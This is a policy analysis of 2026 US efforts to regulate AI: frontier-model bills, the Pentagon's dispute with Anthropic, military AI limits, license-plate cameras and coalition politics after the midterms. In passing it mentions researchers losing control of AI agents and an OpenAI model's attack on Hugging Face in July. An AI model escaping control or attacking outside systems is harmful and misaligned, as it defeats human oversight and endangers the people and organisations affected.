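Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of their draft on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors lead with catastrophic risk but promise to protect innovation in nearly every statement. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding that such a disaster was imminent.

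The bill would have replaced state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and many outside groups objected. On September 16 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked senators to set binding government standards without limiting stronger state laws. The signers included the children's safety group Common Sense Media; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is concerned about human extinction; and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Members of the 2025 coalition against a ban on state AI laws had begun jointly asking for a federal law.

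By December Trahan had produced a revised FRONTIER Act that lets states go further. Obernolte, who had always wanted preemption, was no longer formally on the bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. The revision appears to have satisfied one group of critics but lost the bill its Republican backers.

Two stronger proposals appeared in the same week. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Don Beyer (D-VA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

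| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Three Republicans and three Democrats in July; no Republicans on the revision | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Leading argument | Catastrophic risk, without slowing innovation | Losing control of AI | Companies should not police themselves |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
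| Main power | Blocking dangerous models, with no binding safety standards | Approval before any release | Binding standards, blocking releases, limits on the pace of development |
| Stronger state laws | Allowed in the revision | Allowed | Allowed |
| Status, early December 2026 | Revision pending | Introduced | Discussion draft |

All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but their sponsors make different arguments. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) describes researchers losing control of AI agents as "science fiction come to life". He also says Congress failed on social media and must not fail again, which draws on the older complaint about technology companies.

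The SAFE AI Act's sponsors rely on that complaint even more. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican on any of the three current proposals, talked about companies showing "they've done their homework" and about leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards, but didn't mention catastrophe. Hostility to self-regulation and respect for states helped defeat Cruz's ban, and they also helped attract a Republican to the most demanding of the three bills.

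That bill would let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. According to Hashim and colleagues, regulators could in effect ban AI research done entirely by AI. The bill would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways the developers did not intend. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

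Another attempt at a bipartisan law had already stalled. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state laws. Two weeks later Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat he was negotiating with, said their AI safety talks were at a standstill. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the floor by September 17.

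### What has become law

Congress has passed at least one law on moral grounds that is aimed partly at AI. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Supporters told stories of teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025. Trump signed it that May, six weeks before the Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws.

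The House vote is stronger evidence than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, because members voted on a single bill rather than a paragraph in a huge one. But the law required very little of AI companies. It punishes people who post the images and regulates the websites that host them. Several large technology companies supported it, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. Privacy and free-speech groups warned that websites would remove legal material to be safe, but no large industry stood to lose a product.

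Appeals to protect children have done less well when they threaten a business. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that included the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make social media companies take reasonable steps to protect minors. House Republican leaders worried about its effect on speech and did not bring it to the floor that year. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that their objections remained a year later, and that the fight over the AI ban might make the talks harder to restart.

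Rules for chatbots resemble the Kids Online Safety Act more than the Take It Down Act, because they would change how companies design products that many teenagers already use. In June 2026 Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to protect children's safety and privacy and give parents more control. In *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*, Curtis's office presents the bill as a response to children relying on chatbots for emotional support. Curtis also promised that the bill would preserve American leadership in innovation, so he addressed the argument about China even when proposing a child-safety bill.

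## Do the same frames work against the government's own use of AI?

Privacy arguments have persuaded dozens of cities to shut down license-plate cameras since 2025, but they have had much less effect on the Pentagon. In 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for refusing to allow two military uses of its models, and turned to the company's competitors. Courts have split over whether the blacklisting was legal. Congress has drafted limits on military AI, but most of what it has enacted only requires the Pentagon to report what it is doing.

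### A supplier refuses

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

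Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He opposed surveillance on privacy grounds. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. On weapons, he argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, but said such weapons might one day be vital to national defense. More reliable models would remove that objection, so it is closer to the complaint that a program does not work than to the claim that it is wrong in itself.

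Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to do either, and that a contractor should not decide how the military uses what it buys. The sides therefore disagreed less about the uses than about who had the authority to rule them out. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had written in January that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI models that do not reliably do what people intend.

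Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to accept his terms. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Amodei refused. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

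Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes but said its contract contained similar limits, and after public criticism it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Something similar happened in 2018, when thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract end, and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

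The administration has since made it easier to replace a supplier that refuses. On June 5 Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing rules within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors", according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defense bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

### Two courts, two answers

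The Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations illegal, concluding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to treat continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law. Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling supports the restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on defense contractors' use of it in their Pentagon work.

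Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither could settle whether the military may use AI to watch Americans or choose targets. Evidence that officials had punished a critic persuaded the judge in San Francisco, while the majority in Washington deferred to the Pentagon on security. Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court, filed on October 13, also relies on the abuse-of-power argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

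The full court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He notes that the same court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Human control in the defense bills

Since 2012, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to control the weapon. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, describes a person assessing the area and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

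Congress has addressed the subject in each of the last three defense acts. The table compares those provisions with the two versions of the fiscal year 2027 bill that committees approved.

| Defense bill | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive | Enacted |
| 2025 | Yearly reports, through 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves or deploys | Enacted |
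| 2026 | Notice within 30 days when officials waive the directive's review process | Enacted |
| 2027, House version | An updated weapons policy within a year that preserves human command responsibility | Not law as of December 8 |
| 2027, Senate committee version | Bans on some uses of AI in nuclear launches, lethal force and domestic monitoring | Not law as of December 8 |

The three enacted requirements let members of Congress learn what the Pentagon is doing without taking any weapon away from it. The act for 2025 also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Military leaders already accepted this principle, so Congress took nothing from them. The 2006 ban on fetus farming passed easily for a similar reason.

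Congress has been readier to ban AI when the supplier is foreign. The act for 2026 bars the government from using certain foreign products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security frame led Congress to ban these products, but worries about autonomous weapons led it only to require notification in the same law.

The dispute with Anthropic pushed some senators to ask for more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes spring proposals from Democratic senators including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin, Mark Kelly and Kirsten Gillibrand. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted most of a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, and substantial parts of one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text as part of the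 starting draft, and on June 10 the committee approved the whole defense bill 18 to 9.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the limits to the dispute in its headline, and they do look like Anthropic's terms with a nuclear clause added. The details are much less strict. Reed and Coons's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* begins by making it Pentagon policy "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, under human oversight. Each of its three prohibitions is narrower than it sounds:

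- **Nuclear weapons.** The Pentagon could not use AI for the decision to launch. It could still use AI to help choose targets, which Gillibrand's bill would have forbidden.
- **Lethal force.** Autonomous weapons could not kill "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill sorts weapons into two levels according to how dangerous a malfunction would be, but does not spell out how much a person must decide at either level. Operators would have to be able to shut a weapon down.
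- **Domestic surveillance.** The Pentagon could not use AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

The last exception concedes much of what Anthropic was defending. Amodei had complained that existing law already allows too much, and the Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses. The clause applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems meant to cover records the government buys, but officials could answer that the purchases are legal.

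The bill would also allow approval of weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify Congress's defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. An administration might argue that it could ignore the objection because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983. Reed and Coons, like Amodei, treat full autonomy largely as a question of reliability.

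The moral argument is clearer in Kelly's amendment, which requires commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) presents it as a response to concern among the public and allies about the country's legal and ethical exposure. But a responsibility requirement is easier to accept than a ban, because the military can keep using the weapon as long as somebody answers for it. By contrast, naming a person responsible for the bets would not have satisfied critics of the Policy Analysis Market.

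No floor vote on the whole defense bill has measured support for these limits. The House passed its version by 216 to 212, and E&E News' *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* reported that most Democrats turned against it because it authorized more than $1 trillion during a war with Iran. Conservative amendments also reduced its support. In the Senate, a July 14 motion to take up the committee's bill won 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but needed 60.

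On December 8 Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, put forward a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Its research provisions set autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and call for a plan for drone-based reconnaissance units. The Senate committee's limits on AI will bind the Pentagon only if the final law keeps them.

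If it does, Congress will have fixed in statute a standard the administration can now rewrite. Trump's June 5 order told Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. But enforcement might be weak, because the administration had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the weapons. Congress has also given little support to the committee it created in the 2026 act to plan for advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months.

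### License-plate cameras

Local governments have gone further than Congress. Flock Safety sells police departments cameras that photograph passing cars and use AI to record each car's plate, make, color and distinguishing marks. Departments can search one another's records, so a camera in one town can help officers in another state. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had been running searches for federal immigration agents.

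NPR counted at least 30 localities that switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. These are a small share of Flock's business, since the company says it works with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

Most of the cities that explained their decisions cited federal access to the records, and few gave cost as the main reason. Austin, Texas, let its contract expire in June 2025 after residents objected that immigration agents could use the data. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract that August, after a state audit found that Flock had let Customs and Border Protection search Illinois records despite a state law against sharing them for immigration enforcement. Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras in February 2026 after its police found that federal agencies had searched the city's records without permission.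 In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the final trigger was Flock's installation of two cameras without the city's knowledge.

Privacy and immigration are hard to separate here. The cameras had recorded everyone's movements for years, and many cities had bought them with little protest. The prospect that the Trump administration would use the records for deportations changed that. This resembles the Democrats' revolt over Section 702, which was also about who controlled the surveillance. The cameras may therefore become acceptable again in some of these cities under another president, or if a company can convincingly keep federal agencies out.

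Local officials could also act on that distrust quickly. A camera contract is cheap, comes up for renewal every few years and supports few local jobs. The police usually defended the cameras as a way to find stolen cars and suspects, but a council member who votes against the cameras does not risk blame for a terrorist attack. Even so, after Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension in May 2025, Mayor Mike Johnston kept the cameras running with a smaller contract that did not need council approval.

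Courts have been less receptive. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, did not violate the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, because they could not track all of a person's movements. Under that reasoning, a court could rule differently if a city installed many more cameras.

### Who can make a refusal last?

| Who acted | What they stopped | What moved them | What continued |
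|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two uses of its own models | Privacy, unreliable weapons | Pentagon contracts with its competitors |
| Flock | Its trial projects with federal agencies, in August 2025 | Illinois's audit | Searches by local police |
| Courts | One of two designations of Anthropic | Evidence of retaliation | The other designation |
| Congress | Government use of some foreign AI | Security | Autonomous weapons, with reports |
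| Cities | At least 30 camera networks | Distrust of immigration enforcement, privacy | Cameras in neighboring towns |

Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier's power is limited, because a company can withhold only its own product and has little protection if the government retaliates. A city has more control because it is the customer, and nobody else can buy cameras on its behalf. Illinois did better still by setting a legal condition in advance. Auditors could check compliance with it, and Flock had to change its practice across many towns at once.

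Neither cities nor states can stop the federal government's surveillance, though. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has its own face-recognition app and has hired the software company Palantir to help it track people for deportation. In July 2025, Congress gave the agency about $75 billion in a law from which senators had just removed the ban on state AI rules.

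## Which coalitions could govern advanced AI?

Private companies pay for most advanced AI development, so Congress can't govern it by canceling a contract, as a city can with license-plate cameras. Congress would have to pass new rules, which takes a different kind of coalition. The most promising one would join critics of the technology companies with members worried about hacking and loss of control. So far it includes many Democrats and a few Republicans, but they have not united behind a single bill.

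### Why stopping is easier than governing

The main argument against expecting past victories to carry over to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most victories over government technology programs were refusals of money, renewal or permission.
2. A refusal needs only a blocking coalition, whose members can have opposite reasons.
3. Governing advanced AI needs an enacting coalition, which must settle on one text and then keep an agency funded.
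4. Success at stopping programs is therefore weak evidence that the same people could govern AI.

The record supports the claim about refusals. Of the 15 programs that opponents stopped, Congress ended seven by denying or prohibiting funding, and officials dropped six without a vote. Laws written mainly for that purpose ended the other two, the British identity cards and the NSA's collection of telephone records. Only the telephone-records law replaced the old system with a new one.

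Politicians can also block something together while wanting different things. The Democrats and Republicans who let Section 702 lapse had different goals, as did the 99 senators who voted against barring state AI rules. Forbidding funding requires a majority in both chambers, but those members only have to agree on a sentence of legislative text.

Legislators can agree on the text of a law without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and the Dickey-Wicker rider on embryo research has lasted 30 years on the basis of one. By contrast, Laffin (2026) argues in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to* that AI rules require a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small.

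Keeping a regulator funded may be harder. Congress could create one in 2027, and a later Congress could forbid it to spend money on reviewing models, as Congress has done with the FDA and trials of edited embryos. That spending rider works as a ban on the trials, because nobody may test a new treatment on patients without going through the FDA. A similar rider would hold back AI models only if the law required approval before release. If the law required only reports and audits, blocking the regulator's spending would free companies from oversight. A licensing law would be hard to pass, but under one, later blocking coalitions would promote caution.

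### When stopping a program did lead to rules

Some programs left lasting rules behind them, usually within a few years.

| Program | Ended | What followed | Why the people it bound could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee study, in which federal doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated | 1972 | National Research Act, 1974, which led to review boards for research on people | Universities wanted federal grants |
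| NSA collection of international telegrams | 1975 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Agents and telephone companies wanted legal certainty |
| Supersonic airliner | 1971 | Federal ban on civilian supersonic flights over land, 1973 | No American company was building one |
| National Data Center | 1968 | Privacy Act, 1974 | It had many exceptions and no permanent regulator |

These cases weaken the argument, because critics who helped expose a program sometimes later wrote the law. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Tuskegee study and was a leading sponsor of both the research law and the surveillance law. The Privacy Act is less encouraging. Senator Sam Ervin wanted a permanent body to oversee federal databases, but even after Watergate, Congress agreed only to a temporary study commission.

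Three of the four sets of rules applied to the government itself or to people who took its money. The ban on supersonic flights applied to private airlines, but the Federal Aviation Administration could impose it because Congress had given it power over aircraft noise in 1968. Without an existing regulator, private conduct can go unregulated for a long time. President Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969, but Congress did not make it a federal crime for private citizens to develop them until 1990.

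### What remains without a budget line

Digging for the Super Collider stopped when Congress refused to fund it, but if Congress refused to fund AI, the companies would carry on with their investors' money. This is the main reason the history of government programs may mislead us about AI. Officials and legislators still have six ways to influence AI development.

| Lever | Who controls it | Needs a new federal law? | Main weakness |
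|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Agencies, Congress, states, cities | No | Another supplier can take the contract |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | No | Officials can lift them without a vote |
| Data-center permits | Mostly local governments | No | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Liability | Courts, state legislatures, Congress | Only for a national rule | It usually works after the harm |
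| Licensing | Congress | Yes | It needs an expert agency with a budget |
| Preemption | Congress | Yes | It removes state rules and may add nothing |

The Trump administration used procurement and export controls against Anthropic in 2026 because it could do so without Congress. Export controls on chips may get stronger. Hashim and colleagues report that members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at hearings in early December over chips diverted to China.

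Liability would require Congress to agree on who pays when a model causes harm, but because the courts already exist, Congress would not have to staff an agency and fund it every year, as it would with licensing. Preemption of state laws is useful mainly for bargaining. Many companies want it most, so sponsors can offer it in exchange for companies' support for federal rules, although each offer so far has lost the sponsors other supporters.

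### Five groups and what they want

Five groups in Congress have reasons to limit AI. The table is partly an inference from what their members have sponsored and opposed.

| Group | Would vote for | Would refuse | Prominent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil libertarians | Warrants for searches of Americans' data, limits on AI surveillance | More power for agencies to collect data | Ron Wyden (D), Mike Lee (R) |
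| Child-safety advocates | Safety duties for chatbots | Overriding state child-safety laws | Richard Blumenthal (D), John Curtis (R) |
| Security hawks | Tests of hacking ability, controls on chips | Rules that slow American companies but not Chinese ones | Jim Himes (D), Jim Banks (R) |
| Labor and populist critics | Liability, protections for workers, limits on data centers | Legal shields for companies | Bernie Sanders (independent), Josh Hawley (R) |
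| Fiscal critics | Refusing subsidies and bailouts | A large new agency | No clear leader |

The groups' goals conflict. To keep minors away from a chatbot, a company has to check everyone's age, which can mean collecting identity documents that civil libertarians don't want it to have. Civil libertarians and security hawks have also fought each other for years over Section 702.

Security hawks disagree among themselves too. Republican Representative Babin (2026) writes in *Trump sees the China threat* that winning the race with China depends on smart policy, not government control. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, compares AI to nuclear power. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), she wants a committee of both chambers modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee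 had great influence, but critics thought it was too close to the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

Populists on the left and the right distrust any bill that AI companies like. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Democrats don't use existing laws, and suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may favor a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, complains that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws.

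A company's support for an AI bill can help win over business-minded Republicans, but it can also lose populists. Anthropic gave populists some grounds for suspicion in October, when it was circulating a draft federal bill that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to keeping dangerous models off the market.

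Fiscal critics have little to vote on until public money is at stake. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop the industry's borrowing, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a bailout. A loan guarantee would create a federal commitment, which AI now lacks, and opponents could attack it every year, as they attacked the financing plan for the Clinch River reactor.

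### Which groups already share a text

| Proposal | Sponsors or supporters | Groups it joins | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants for Section 702 searches, 2024 | Members of both parties | Civil libertarians of both parties | Failed on a tie |
| Mandatory federal testing of advanced models, 2025 | Blumenthal, Hawley | Child-safety advocates, populists | Not enacted |
| Reports on layoffs caused by AI, 2025 | Mark Warner (D), Hawley | Security hawks, populists | Not enacted |
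| American buyers first in line for advanced chips, 2025 | Elizabeth Warren (D), Banks | Populists, security hawks | Passed the Senate in a defense bill, then dropped |
| Chatbot safety for children, 2026 | Adam Schiff (D), Curtis | Child-safety advocates of both parties | Introduced |

Hawley appears twice because he attacks technology companies over both children and jobs. The chip proposal went furthest, probably because it could be attached to the defense bill and named a foreign rival.

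Advocacy groups have reached broader agreement than members of Congress have. The September letter to senators from Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations called for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and no limits on stronger state laws. The signers included consumer, family-policy, child-safety and AI-safety groups, as well as Demand Progress Action, which is linked to the campaign for surveillance reform. They left chatbot rules for children out of their minimum demands, although several of them work mainly on children's safety. No labor unions or groups known for seeking cuts to government spending signed.

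Of the three frontier AI bills now in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the letter's requests. The outside groups have therefore agreed on terms close to those of the most demanding bill, which has only one Republican sponsor and is far short of the votes it needs to pass.

A new House caucus might narrow that gap. Newsweek reports that Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia are starting it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides rejects the idea that the only choices are doing nothing and banning AI. Regular discussion across party lines may bring in members whom a briefing would not, as in the state legislature where Adam Zelizer ran his experiments.

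### Does early agreement last?

State legislatures began regulating AI before Congress did, and their experience suggests that agreement between the parties weakens as the rules get tougher. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad bipartisan support, even for regulation.

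They argue that this happened because neither party yet owned the issue. Sponsors relied on academics whom both sides trusted. They could also choose which policy area to place a bill in, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". An algorithm that helps set insurance prices, for example, can be treated as a matter for insurance regulators or as a question of racial justice, and the second is more likely to divide the parties. The openings narrowed as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, lobbyists became better organized, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

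Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators the researchers emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The case studies covered only laws that had passed, which probably makes agreement look more common than it was.

Legislators' votes give a less hopeful picture. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues) covers more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 state roll calls between 2019 and 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection bills, such as limits on algorithms in hiring, while votes on bills to promote the industry showed no clear party pattern. The split over consumer protection matters for frontier AI because every serious proposal puts duties on companies. States were also less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was rising,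 so a recession might weaken the coalition even if voters blamed AI for lost jobs.

Both studies end before ChatGPT appeared, and the danger has changed since then. A bill about hacking and weapons is a national security bill, and Republicans are more comfortable with government power in national security than in consumer protection. If Jacobson and colleagues are right, sponsors who want Republican votes should present testing as a security measure and send the bill to security committees. They might then lose civil libertarians, who would worry about giving the intelligence agencies more control.

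### What the midterms changed

The November 2026 elections left Democrats with at least 258 House seats (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026) and at least 54 Senate seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). The table assumes 258 and 54, with every member voting and no Democrat defecting.

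| Step | Votes needed in the House | Republicans needed | Votes needed in the Senate | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill the president will sign | 218 | 0 | 60, to end debate | 6 |
| Override a veto | 290 | 32 | 67 | 13 |

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Most AI bills would therefore need enough Republican votes to override a veto. In 2006, supporters of stem-cell research had majorities in both chambers but could not override President Bush's veto.

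Democrats may not stay united either. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. The new members include at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America and senators from states that Trump carried.

The election results don't clearly show that promising AI rules helped candidates win. Trahan (2026), a Democrat who sponsors such rules, says in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that candidates who promised them won. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, put $79 million of AI money into 68 races. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light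 regulation and one set of national rules. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Most of the Republicans either group backed in the closest races lost, so the national swing to Democrats probably mattered more than candidates' views on AI.

The result of New York's June primary is no easier to interpret. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

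Local votes on data centers are better evidence, because people were voting on the issue itself. Voters sided against them in 40 of 41 measures. But many people oppose data centers because of electricity bills and may have no opinion about testing AI models. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has named consumers' energy costs as a priority. A focus on energy costs could produce a popular AI law that doesn't regulate the most dangerous models.

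Legislators may also fear political money less than they did. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that cryptocurrency industry super PACs influenced Congress mainly because lawmakers feared them, and that big losses have weakened that fear. The same may be true of AI money. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, but its opponents are spending too. Public First's advocacy arm began a $15 million effort in July to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

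The most certain change is that Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony. Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressives, wants AI executives to testify under oath. These powers could matter more than speeches, because evidence of concealed accidents at an AI company could change votes, as the watchdog's report on the NSA's telephone records did.

### Predictions for the next Congress

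The next Congress sits from January 2027 to January 2029. If past government programs are a good guide, we should expect the following.

| If | Then | This would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a stand-alone law restricting AI companies | The first one will be about children, chips or data centers | A law on licensing frontier models comes first |
| Trump still opposes mandatory rules and there is no AI disaster | Any binding rules for frontier models will pass inside a must-pass bill | A separate frontier AI bill becomes law |
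| Trump signs a frontier AI law | It will limit state laws or shield companies from some lawsuits | He signs one that does neither |
| Trump vetoes a frontier AI law | The House will fall short of an override | Both chambers override him |
| Supporters try to bar state AI laws without adding federal standards | They will fail again | Congress enacts the ban |
| Congress creates an AI regulator | Opponents will propose a rider to restrict its spending within two years | Nobody does |

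The prediction about barring state laws is the safest, because a ban would need support from the new Democratic majorities. The prediction about what Trump would sign is much less certain, since his administration changed its position on testing so quickly after Mythos. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more hopeful about a federal standard, though she also expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

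### Why the precedents could mislead

Drug regulation may be a better comparison for the private AI industry than government programs are. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies in 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his bill had stalled. Then newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. That October Congress unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. The coalition that passed the law formed within months because a bill was ready when the scandal came.

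Something similar could happen with AI. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation is much more likely than people think. But in 1962 Congress gave new powers to an agency that already reviewed every new drug, whereas the Commerce Department's AI testing office has no comparable authority over AI models. An OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July led to bills and hearings but no law in the following four months, so near misses may not be enough to get legislation passed.

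The pace of AI development is another problem for these predictions. Opponents of wasteful programs typically needed four years to win, while the most capable models now change every few months. Even the SAFE AI Act includes an 18-month delay. If the historical pattern holds and a coalition slowly forms around a compromise, the law could still arrive too late to affect the models that worried its sponsors.

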